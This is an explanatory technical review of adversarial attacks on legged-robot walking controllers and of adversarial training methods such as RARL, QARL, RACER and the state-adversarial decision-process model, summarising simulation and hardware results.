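A more obvious objective for the adversary would be the negative of the robot's own reward, which would make this a zero-sum game. An adversary trained with this objective made ANYmal walk badly but not fall.

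A walking controller's reward includes penalties for poor speed tracking, high torques and awkward foot movements. Suppose these penalties leave a robot that staggers under attack with −0.5 points per step. If it staggers for another 200 steps, its total drops by 100 points. If it falls, the run ends and the remaining steps add nothing. An adversary that minimizes the total reward will therefore keep the robot on its feet.

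An adversary rewarded with the negative of the robot's reward can make the robot fall when that reward is simpler. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated ANYmal to run, using a reward with only two terms, a bonus for forward speed and a small penalty for torque. An undisturbed robot ran at 3.7 m/s on flat ground and earned about 0.98 points per step. A fall forfeits this large positive reward, so the adversary gains by causing one. The adversary falsified the robot's sensor readings and caused 4 falls in 10 runs on flat ground, 3 in 10 on hills and 3 in 10 among obstacles. Random noise within the same budget caused one fall in 30 runs.

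These numbers are too small to rank the attacks. Two simpler methods, which look only at the robot's next action, also caused 4 falls in 10 on flat ground. The attack also altered joint angles and joint speeds, which Shi and colleagues did not alter.

### Random pushes, human attackers and the blind controller

In the first test, Shi and colleagues commanded the blind controller to walk forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground. The adversary could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, but it could push sideways in only one direction.

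They compared it with four standard push tests within the same force limit:

- a constant force, chosen at random
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

Engineers still test walking controllers mainly with random runs and fixed sets of tests. *AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoids, warns that random runs alone can hide failures, and it adds scripted tests such as a steady sweep through the commanded speeds. A fixed script is easy to repeat, but it can't respond to the robot's movements. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* measures robustness as the average survival rate over a fixed grid of disturbances, which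 was 77% for the new controller and 50% for the controller it builds on.

Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with robotics experience to attack the blind controller in simulation, and only three made the robot fall. Each volunteer had five minutes with a joystick and could push the body with up to 100 newtons and override the sideways and turning commands.

| Attacker | Average time until the fall | Average roll speed in the fall |
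|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Volunteer 2 | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Volunteer 3 | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned adversary | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

To make the contest fairer, the team trained a new adversary that had no joint readings and could change its output only five times a second. It still won easily, so the earlier result doesn't depend on changing the force faster than a human could. The comparison remains uneven, because the adversary could practise over many simulated runs while each volunteer had five minutes. But it does show that a short manual test by experts is weak evidence of safety.

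### Attacking the field-tested controller

The limits were much tighter for the field-tested controller:

| Channel | Largest disturbance | Largest change per 0.02 s |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways; 0.5 rad/s turning | 0.05 m/s; 0.05 rad/s |
| Orientation estimate | 3 degrees in roll, pitch and yaw | 0.3 degrees |
| Forces on the feet | 15 N | 1.5 N |

A force of 15 newtons is roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg mass, or 3% of the weight of a 50 kg robot. The orientation error takes at least 0.4 seconds to swing from one extreme to the other.

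Within these limits, the team trained a separate adversary for each of the seven combinations of the three channels. Only the four adversaries that used two or more channels succeeded, so testing each channel separately would not have revealed the controller's weakness.

The attack on the real robot altered only its commands and its orientation estimate. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but not with errors of up to 2 degrees. To protect the hardware, the operators stopped the trials just before the robot hit the ground. Its loss of balance looked unrecoverable, but only the simulated robot fell all the way.

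Errors of this size occur without an attacker. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's orientation estimate with a motion-capture system while it walked over a flat indoor floor, and the peak error was almost 3 degrees. Errors tend to be larger on rough or slippery ground. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal use is "non-negligible". The size of the errors supports this, but for the robot to fall, the errors must also come in a harmful order and coincide with harmful commands. The experiment doesn't measure how often that happens by chance.

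In simulation, the adversary also used the terrain. Near stairs, it turned the robot and steered it towards the edge before tipping it over. On flat ground, it attacked at once. A robot's margin may therefore be larger on a laboratory floor than on a staircase, even with the same controller and budget.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of security flaws, cites the study as evidence that attackers can exploit vulnerable phases of the robot's stride. That claim goes beyond the experiments. The adversary's observations included the phase of the stride, so it could have timed its attacks that way, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether it did.

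The weakness can also affect controllers that do not use neural networks. The team applied the same method to a model predictive controller, which plans each movement from an explicit physical model of the robot. Using the same limits, they attacked the commands and orientation estimate of a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot, and made it fall too.

### Whether domain randomisation is enough

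The blind controller had never experienced random pushes in training, so it was easy to attack. To test whether domain randomisation would have protected it, Shi and colleagues trained two more controllers, one without random pushes and one with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. They then trained an adversary against each controller and gradually lowered the adversary's maximum force until the robot stayed up.

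The controller trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks than the one trained without them. It still fell under a learned attack whose forces stayed within the 100-newton limit used in its training. A third version, which had also trained against a learned adversary, withstood the strongest attacks.

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Random disturbances and a learned adversary acted through the same channels and within the same limits. A controller trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and in none under the learned attack.

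This adversary could disturb the robot's actions, motor settings, joint torques and readings of its own body. It could also rescale and shift the robot's measurements of the ground ahead. Shi and colleagues had not disturbed the ground measurements and named that as a limitation, because they doubted that their method could learn sequences of 208 numbers at a time.

The adversary also decided when to attack. At each step it chose whether to interfere at all, and it paid a fixed penalty λ whenever it did:

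maximise E( attack rewards ) − λ × (number of steps attacked)

In one run, the adversary left the robot alone on flat ground and interfered briefly as the robot was about to climb stairs, and the robot fell. A defence that looks for continuous interference could miss an attack like this.

Some newer training methods use disturbances that fall between random and adversarial. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes training in which a neural network with random weights, changed at the start of each run, adds torques to a humanoid's joints. The torques depend on the robot's state, as an adversary's would, but the method does not search for harmful ones.

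### The repair and its limits

An attack that topples a robot in simulation can also be used to train its controller. Shi and colleagues continued training the field-tested controller from its existing weights, with the same reward. In 5% of cases, they replaced the random disturbances with the learned adversary. They kept the share small because the adversary topples robots so easily that a larger share can make the controller overcautious.

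They then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller. None made the robot fall, in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot also withstood additional pushes from an operator during the hardware trials. On a wet, slippery whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but stayed up with the repaired one.

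The repair had little effect on ordinary performance. Across four types of terrain, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 m/s. Average joint torque rose slightly on flat ground and stairs and fell on the other two terrains.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues went further on the G1 by alternating between training the adversary and training the controller. The controller succeeded in 95.7% of simulated runs under the learned attack and 97.4% under random disturbances. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they don't report training a new adversary against the finished controller, so the 95.7% figure may overstate its robustness.

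On the real G1 they tested terrain and not attacks, with 20 attempts on each of five surfaces:

| Surface | Trained with domain randomisation | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

In total, the adversarially trained controller succeeded in 90 out of 100 attempts, compared with 64 for the other controller. Nobody was attacking the robot on the stairs, so the result supports the idea that training against an adversary can also prepare a controller for ordinary difficulties.

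*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports a similar benefit for another two-legged robot when the commanded speed contained random errors. At the highest noise level, the controller trained with an adversary succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 12% for the one trained without.

A failed re-attack still does not prove that the controller is safe, because each training run of the adversary tends to settle on one way of making the robot fall, and a controller can have several weaknesses. For example, after Shi and colleagues repaired the blind controller against pushes from one side, a new adversary that could push from both sides made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing from the side the first adversary could not use.

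In a second version of the experiment, they trained the blind controller with random forces that came mostly from the front and back. The first adversary found that the controller was weak against pushes to the left. After the first repair, it was weak against pushes to the right, which a second adversary found. After the second repair, the robot resisted pushes from both sides.

Changing the weights of the bonuses can uncover other kinds of damage. Different weights led the adversary to make the robot's body strike one of its front legs, or to drive a knee motor beyond its torque limit. An adversary rewarded only for falls might never find these failures.

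The failed re-attacks at 5 degrees are some evidence that the repair made the controller more robust, because the same method had succeeded at 3 degrees before the repair. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. They also applied forces only in simulation, so no experiment on the real robot directly tested the margin against combined attacks that include forces.

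### Attacks through terrain and software

Searching for many different failures at once can reveal more weaknesses. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) attacked controllers this way by varying the shape of the ground. Their main target was a learned controller for Cassie, a two-legged robot, in simulation. The robot had 20 seconds to cross a field 16 metres long and 8 metres wide.

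Each field had eight smooth bumps or hollows, up to 25 cm high or deep, and 64 numbers described their positions and shapes. The search tested the robot on each field 20 times from slightly different starting positions and recorded which problems occurred, such as stumbling, hard footfalls or drifting off course. It sorted the fields by their mixture of problems and kept the hardest field for each mixture. It also favoured fields on which the robot failed in the same way every time, because a failure that depends on a tiny change in the starting position is hard to study.

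After about eight hours on two graphics cards, the search had collected 930 difficult fields. On 598 of them, the robot's pelvis hit the ground in at least one of the 20 attempts. One field showed that the robot consistently turned to one side on a narrow platform, but only if the platform had a particular width. Hand-made test courses could easily have missed that. The search found similar problems for a simulated ANYmal. Since the ground can't react to the robot during a run, the method doesn't find the timed sequences that Shi and colleagues used.

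Terrain attacks, like pushes, involve no false readings. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) led a real G1 into collisions using ordinary task requests, which also involve none.

AI systems can now also write attacks on walking robots as ordinary software. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents (language models that write and test programs) develop attacks and defences for a simulated G1 robot that had to walk 3 metres over flat ground. The attack programs could send messages on the robot's internal network, and the defence could check incoming data before the walking policy used it. Over eight rounds, each side received the other's previous programs and the results.

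Without a defence, the attacks stopped the robot from reaching its goal in 30 of 40 runs. The team then ran each of those 30 attacks three times against the defence from the same round, and the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs. The failures include both falls and runs in which the robot went off course. All these results come from a single eight-round experiment with one simple task.

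False tilt readings were among the attacks that caused falls. An early defence rejected readings above 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees), but the attack raised the false tilt gradually, so the early values passed the check. The defending agent lowered the limit to 0.22 radians (about 13 degrees), and the robot then completed two of three runs. A 3-degree error, the size that unbalanced the real ANYmal, would still pass this check when the robot is upright. Lowering the limit to 3 degrees would reject the normal sway of a walking robot, so a defence against small errors needs either another source of tilt information or a policy that tolerates the errors.

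## Training against an opponent that applies forces

Shi and colleagues retrained ANYmal's controller against the adversary that had unbalanced it, following an approach that was already several years old. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots alongside a second network that pushed them, so that the controller and its opponent improved together. The method is usually called RARL.

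### Modelling errors as forces

The main aim of RARL was to make policies work outside the simulator that produced them. Its central idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs controllers for the worst possible disturbance. The H-infinity gain of a machine is the largest factor by which it can amplify a disturbance, whatever the disturbance's pattern over time. If wₜ is the disturbance at step t and zₜ is the quantity the engineer wants to keep small, the design goal is

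√(z₀² + z₁² + …) ≤ γ × √(w₀² + w₁² + …) for every sequence w

with the gain γ below a chosen limit. The toy tilt model from earlier has a gain of 10, and a steady disturbance is its worst case.

An engineer can also treat a simulator's errors as disturbing forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves as if somebody were pushing its feet backwards. If the real torso is 1 kg heavier, the extra mass adds about 10 newtons of weight and resists every acceleration. A controller that withstands all forces up to some limit therefore also withstands the modelling errors that amount to such forces, and engineers don't have to list those errors in advance, as they do for domain randomisation. The argument is incomplete, though, because an adversary that pushes only on a foot can't reproduce every effect of a heavier torso.

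Morimoto and Doya had already combined H-infinity control with reinforcement learning in 2005. Pinto and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks.

### The game and its training loop

At each step both networks observe the robot's true state sₜ. The controller μ chooses an action aₜ, the adversary ν chooses a force fₜ, and the simulator computes the next state from both. The controller receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, which makes this a zero-sum game:

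maximise over μ the minimum over ν of E( r(s₀, a₀, f₀) + r(s₁, a₁, f₁) + … )

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone. Computing it exactly is far too expensive for a robot with continuous actions, so Pinto and colleagues approximated it by alternating:

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the controller against it in simulation and use the recorded states, actions and rewards to improve the controller. Do this a set number of times.
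3. Freeze the controller. Run the two against each other again and use the negated rewards to improve the adversary, also a set number of times.
4. Return to step 2.

The largest force the adversary is allowed to apply determines how pessimistic the training is. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the limit rises, the controller trains on runs that would be increasingly rare under natural conditions.

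### Results on five simulated bodies

Pinto and colleagues chose where the adversary could push each body. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts because reinforcement learning results depend heavily on chance. On the two-legged walker, for example, only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produce a stable gait. The table gives the reward of the best policy from each method, tested without adversarial forces.

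| Simulated body | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper, with one leg | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker, with two legs | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best RARL policy scored 7% higher on the runner and 8% higher on the walker, but about 1% lower on the swimmer and hopper. The paper's claim that RARL performs better even without an adversary is based on the average over all 50 policies. RARL's average was higher on every body except the pole, where the two methods were about equal. So part of the benefit was that fewer training runs went wrong.

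The team trained a new adversary against each finished policy, and the RARL policies kept more of their reward. They also did better when the team changed the mass of the torso or pole, or the friction of the ground, without retraining. On the hopper and the runner, the RARL policies earned more reward under most combinations of changed mass and friction. This supports the idea that training against forces prepares a controller for modelling errors. All of these tests measured reward, so they don't show how much force makes a robot start to fall.

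When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down to catch the pole.

### Opponents that are too strong or too predictable

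Pinto and colleagues warned that a large force limit makes learning unstable, and that an adversary with enough force can always prevent the robot from doing its task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) adds that, for machines that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful attack is easier than learning a stable controller. The adversary then improves faster early in training, so the controller experiences little except failure, and its final policy can be less robust than one from ordinary training.

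*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from simulated driving, in which the controller had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 training rounds, the adversary had learned to block the lane completely. The controller's reward dropped to the lowest possible value and stayed there, and its final policy drove the car into the end of the ramp.

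An opponent can also be too weak or too predictable. If the adversary never changes, the controller can memorise its habits, which is why RARL keeps retraining it. Even a learning adversary may become predictable, as Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer found with a simulated car in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The adversary could alter the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values (0.6 m/s² and 4 degrees). In the zero-sum game it almost always used the full amount, since that disrupted the car most, and the controller then coped poorly with other disturbances. Some controllers also became too cautious, and some never recovered from failures early in training.

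### Why alternating updates can destabilise a simple system

These failures could be accidents of large neural networks. To find out, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the method on linear systems with quadratic costs, where mathematics can settle the question. One of their examples has a single state x, a control action u and an adversary's force w:

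xₜ₊₁ = 2.7xₜ − 0.45uₜ − 0.15wₜ

Without control, x is multiplied by 2.7 at every step. The controller applies an input proportional to the state, u = kx, which changes this factor to 2.7 − 0.45k. Without an opponent, x converges to zero if the factor is between −1 and 1, so any k between about 3.8 and 8.2 works.

The game has no hard force limit. The adversary pays for its force instead:

cost = sum over all steps of ( x² + u² − 2.07w² )

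The controller tries to make this cost small, and the adversary tries to make it large.

Suppose training starts from k = 4.6, where the factor is 0.63 and the system looks comfortably stable. The adversary now trains against this frozen controller, also responding in proportion to x. By pushing with w = −2.47x, it can raise the factor to 1, so that x never dies away. The adversary receives a penalty of 12.6x² and a reward of 22.2x² per step, so it gains at every step. Its total score can therefore grow without limit, and training drives it to make the system unstable.

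With k = 6.6 the factor is −0.27. To reach −1, the adversary would have to push with w = 4.87x, which would incur a penalty of 49.1x² for a gain of only 44.6x². It pushes with w = 2.56x instead, and the system remains stable. Zhang, Hu and Başar call such a controller "robustly stabilizing" and show that this condition is equivalent to an H-infinity gain below 1, once the disturbance and the output are scaled by their weights in the cost function. In this system, the condition holds only for k between about 4.95 and 6.66, which is less than half of the range that appears safe without an adversary.

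Even a controller that starts out robust can overfit to a fixed adversary. If the adversary is frozen at w = 2.56x and the controller trains for a long time from k = 6.6, it learns to lower k, because this keeps the adversary applying force, which reduces the controller's cost. Once k drops below 3.8, the controller can no longer stabilise the system by itself and relies on the adversary's force, which now happens to help. When k falls to about 2.9, the system becomes unstable even with that force.

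Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that a different schedule works, in which the adversary trains to completion after each small step of the controller. If the first controller is robustly stabilising and the steps are small enough, every later controller is too, and the process converges to the equilibrium, here at k = 5.50. If the first controller isn't robust, they start by reducing its H-infinity gain directly. The controller with k = 4.6 has a gain of about 1.33. After they reduced it below 1, even alternating single updates of the controller and adversary reached the equilibrium in their simulation.

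The proof covers only linear systems, and a walking robot is far from linear because its dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot lands. The schedule would also be slow, because Shi and colleagues' adversary needed 240 training iterations against one frozen controller, and this method would repeat that work after every controller update. The practical lesson is that a controller can pass every test without disturbances and still be a bad starting point for adversarial training.

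Alternating updates can also stop at the wrong answer. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, illustrate this with a game in which the controller picks one number θ to maximise a score and the adversary picks ω to minimise it:

score = θ²ω² − θω

The equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0, with a score of 0. At θ = 0.5 and ω = 1, the score is −0.25, the worst the controller could do against ω = 1. But the slope is zero there, so gradient training stays at that point. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that gradient training ends at a false solution of this kind whenever it starts with θω above 0.5. Their remedy, Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to every update of both networks, which on average moves training away from such points.

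### Changing the adversary's reward

Several remedies encourage the adversary to apply weaker disturbances. Ma and colleagues added a bonus to its reward for each disturbance that stayed below the maximum. Early in training, almost any disturbance upsets the car, so the adversary earns more reward by pushing gently. Once the controller can handle gentle pushes, stronger ones earn more. In some runs, each player also trained against an average of its opponent's past behaviour, which makes any single pattern of behaviour harder to exploit.

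Only the two changes together worked well. The car drove on an empty three-lane road, and a failure meant leaving the road. With both changes, the controller had no failures under a newly trained adversary, whereas the ordinary controller got rapidly worse as that adversary improved. The combination also improved safety when the team limited how fast the wheels could steer or varied the distance between the axles, but it slightly reduced efficiency. Most of the other adversarially trained controllers did worse than the ordinary one on both efficiency and safety. The steering limit imitated a real test car, but the team did not run the controllers on that car.

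Huang, Xu and colleagues instead reward the adversary for situations that are hard but solvable:

adversary's reward = α × (−controller's reward) + (1 − α) × best achievable reward

A third policy, trained separately in the same conditions, estimates the best achievable reward. Suppose α is 0.5. If the adversary blocks the lane completely, neither the controller nor the third policy can earn anything, and the adversary gets 0. If it creates a difficult merge in which the controller earns 2 points and the third policy earns 10, it gets 4, so it no longer benefits from blocking the lane. On the highway task, the controller learned to merge and then move straight across to the far lane, away from the other car.

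They also changed the order of play. In a Stackelberg game one player commits first and the other responds, much as engineers release a controller before anybody attacks it. When the controller updates its weights, it therefore takes into account how the adversary will react:

total effect of a change = direct effect + effect through the adversary's response

The second term requires a matrix of second derivatives. For a network with 10,000 weights, this matrix has 100 million entries, so the method is hard to scale.

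In a second task, the adversary delayed a simulated lunar lander's engine commands by up to ten steps. The controllers landed robustly when α was 0.4 or 0.5. They were not robust at 0, and they were overcautious at 0.6 and at 1, where the game is zero-sum. The useful range was narrow, but a version that adjusted α automatically did about as well as the best fixed values.

### Changing the adversary's skill or reach

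Another option leaves the adversary's goal alone and makes it clumsy at first. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, call their method QARL. The adversary chooses each force f with a probability proportional to

exp( −(controller's expected reward after f) / temperature )

At a very high temperature, the adversary is equally likely to choose any force. Near zero, it almost always chooses the most harmful one. If one force would leave the controller with a reward of 10 and another with 8, the adversary picks the second about 55% of the time at a temperature of 10 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 1. Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it step by step, but only as long as the controller's reward stays above a set minimum.

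Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with competing methods on 15 simulated tasks. The figures are changes relative to a standard method, soft actor-critic (SAC), trained without an adversary.

| Method | Reward against a new adversary | Reward with changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin noise | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force limit that rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
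| Force limit that rises with the controller's progress | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Raising the adversary's skill thus worked much better than raising its strength. The last two rows are the most directly comparable because they use a similar automatic schedule. The methods in the second and third rows also used a different kind of adversary, which acts through the robot's own motors.

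One experiment comes close to measuring a safety margin. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind across its path. The QARL controller learned to anchor one leg on the ground and walk with the other three. It still reached the goal in wind four times as strong as in training, but the RARL controller, which had settled on a poor strategy, could not reach it.

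An adversary that acts through the motors doesn't need a list of points to push. Kamalaruban and colleagues used this version, which Tessler and colleagues had introduced in 2019, for their tests on eight simulated bodies. The motors carry out a mixture of two commands:

executed action = (1 − δ) × controller's action + δ × adversary's action

With δ = 0.1, the adversary's action makes up 10% of every command. When the body's mass changed, policies trained with Langevin noise kept more reward than those trained with the standard updates. Training with Langevin noise also succeeded on the pole and cart, where the earlier method had failed. An action adversary is easy to set up, needs no access to the simulator's physics, and naturally models weak motors or tampered commands, but it can only cause what the motors could cause. For example, a walker with motors in its hips, knees and ankles has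 no motor that can push its torso sideways, so this training may not prepare it for such a push.

### The risk-sensitive version of 2026

In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, introduced RACER, which builds on QARL. They observed that an unrestrained adversary keeps a simulated walker close to the ground, barely moving, where it learns little about walking. RACER therefore charges the adversary whenever the robot is already in danger:

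adversary's reward = −(controller's reward + R(s))

The risk R(s) grows as the robot passes set thresholds. For the walker, it rises when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, leans away from upright or moves too fast. The adversary can push hard while the robot is steady, but it loses reward if it drives the robot into high-risk states. In a test on the walker, this rule led to higher and steadier rewards than ignoring risk. The reverse rule, where the adversary attacked harder when the robot was in danger, badly destabilised training.

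RACER's second change is a small penalty for differences between the outputs of its two critics, the networks that each estimate future reward. The underlying algorithm uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating reward. Under attack, the two estimates differ more, so the lower one becomes too low.

For the final test, the team froze each controller and continued training an adversary against it. The table shows the average reward and standard deviation over five training runs.

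| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Pole on a cart | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | 499 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average in every row, but the spreads are wide. With five runs per method, its lead on the walker could be chance, and the hopper results are very weak evidence. QARL's large advantage over RARL doesn't reappear in these four tasks. Ordinary SAC scored 261 on the walker without being attacked, so RACER's 300 under attack is a good sign, though subject to the same uncertainty.

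The risk term has a safety drawback that these scores don't measure. The dangerous push for a real robot is often a second one that arrives while it is still recovering from the first. The risk term discourages RACER's adversary from making that push during training, whereas Shi and colleagues' adversary received a bonus for tilting and shaking the robot. Testing RACER against that type of adversary and counting falls would show whether its gentler training leaves a weakness.

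"Risk-sensitive" also has an older meaning, in which the controller itself gives extra weight to bad outcomes. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses a known equivalence between one form of this risk-sensitive training and a zero-sum game against a hypothetical adversary. In principle, then, a cautious enough objective can provide some of the benefit of training against an opponent without a second network.

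The results from Pinto and colleagues to RACER all come from simulation. The hardware evidence for adversarial training comes from the work on ANYmal and the Unitree G1 described earlier, though the ANYmal adversary also falsified the robot's orientation.

### Why resistance to forces does not cover false readings

In RARL, QARL and RACER, the controller always observes the robot's true state, so it can respond to the tilt that a push causes. If the tilt reading is false, the controller corrects for a tilt that doesn't exist and unbalances the robot.

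In the one-dimensional system, a sensor error can shift the state much more than a force of the same size. Suppose the sensor reports x + e, where e is the error. The controller then applies u = k(x + e), and the next state shifts by −0.45ke. At the equilibrium, where k is 5.5, an error of 1 shifts the state by about 2.5, while one unit of the adversary's force shifts it by 0.15. The error is therefore equivalent to a force of more than 16 units, and training against forces would cover it only if the adversary could apply forces that large.

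This conversion works for a linear controller because it multiplies every error by the same factor k, but a neural network has no single factor. It may barely react to a false reading in one posture and react violently to the same error in another. An opponent that only pushes the body never searches for these sensitive postures, so finding them requires an adversary that changes the observations.

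## Training against falsified sensor readings

When an attacker falsifies a robot's sensor readings, the policy chooses actions based on a false state, but those actions move the robot from its true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem mathematically and derives a training method from it.

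### A decision process with false observations

Their model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, adds two things to the ordinary one. An adversary ν replaces the true state s with a false state ν(s), and a set B(s) contains the false states it may choose, for example every reading within ε of the true one. Each time step has two parts:

action: aₜ is drawn from π(a | ν(sₜ))

next state: sₜ₊₁ is drawn from P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ)

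The false state appears only in the first line. A force adversary like RARL's changes the second line instead and leaves the policy's observations accurate. The usual partially observable model doesn't describe falsified readings either, because it assigns a fixed probability to each sensor error, whereas an adversary picks the most harmful one.

For a fixed policy with a small number of states, an engineer can compute the worst adversary exactly. Let W(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s under the worst attack. It satisfies

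W(s) = minimum over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) × E( r + γW(s′) )

The calculation starts with W = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps reduce it to a hundredth of its initial value. Repeating the calculation with larger and larger sets B(s) would show at which budget the worst-case reward becomes unacceptable. A walking robot has far too many states for this calculation, but the result establishes that a worst adversary exists and can be a fixed rule that assigns one false reading to each true state.

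### A three-state example

Finding the best policy against the worst adversary is much harder, as an example from the same paper shows. A machine has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on" (from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1). It earns one point for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning a point at every step gives a total of 100. The adversary may report any state in place of any other.

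| Policy | Worst case from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy earns the full 100 points without an adversary. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary's false reports make the machine always take the wrong action. The adversary reports state 2 whenever the machine is in state 1, and state 1 whenever it is in state 2 or 3.

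A deterministic policy takes the same action every time it receives the same reading, and there are eight such policies for this machine. Six use both actions, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong action, and all six score 0. The other two are the constant policies in the table. None of the eight does as well as the coin toss from every starting state. In an ordinary decision process, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

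The example also has no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to match the 100 that the always-stay policy earns from states 2 and 3, so it would have to stay whenever the reading is 2 or 3. If it sometimes moved on after a reading of 1, the adversary could report 1 in those two states and lower its score there. It would therefore always have to stay, but that earns 0 from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50. An engineer can still maximise an average over starting states, but has to choose how much weight to give each one.

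The coin toss does well because it doesn't depend on the sensor reading, so an adversary gains nothing by falsifying it. A robot needs its sensors, but training can keep its actions from changing abruptly when a reading changes slightly.

### Penalising abrupt changes in the action

Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that the damage from any attack is limited by how much the attack can change the policy's action probabilities. If V(s) is the expected reward without an attack, then for every state

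V(s) − W(s) ≤ α × D

α = 2 × ( 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ) × largest one-step reward

D is the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) over all states s and all permitted false readings ŝ. This distance is 0 when the two action distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

Like the bound on safety cost described earlier, this bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest one-step reward. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the largest possible loss is 100, and the bound falls below that only when D is about 0.5% or less. The bound is useful instead for identifying D as something that training can reduce.

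Total variation distance is awkward to compute, so the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which satisfies D ≤ √(KL / 2). Many robot policies draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution. The network outputs the mean μ(s), and the covariance C is the same in every state. The divergence then has a simple form, and the training penalty adds up its worst value over the states the robot visits:

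penalty = ½ × Σₛ maximum over ŝ in B(s) of ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )ᵀ C⁻¹ ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )

Training maximises the usual objective minus a smoothness penalty weighted by κ. Later work applies the same kind of penalty to policies trained with a safety cost.

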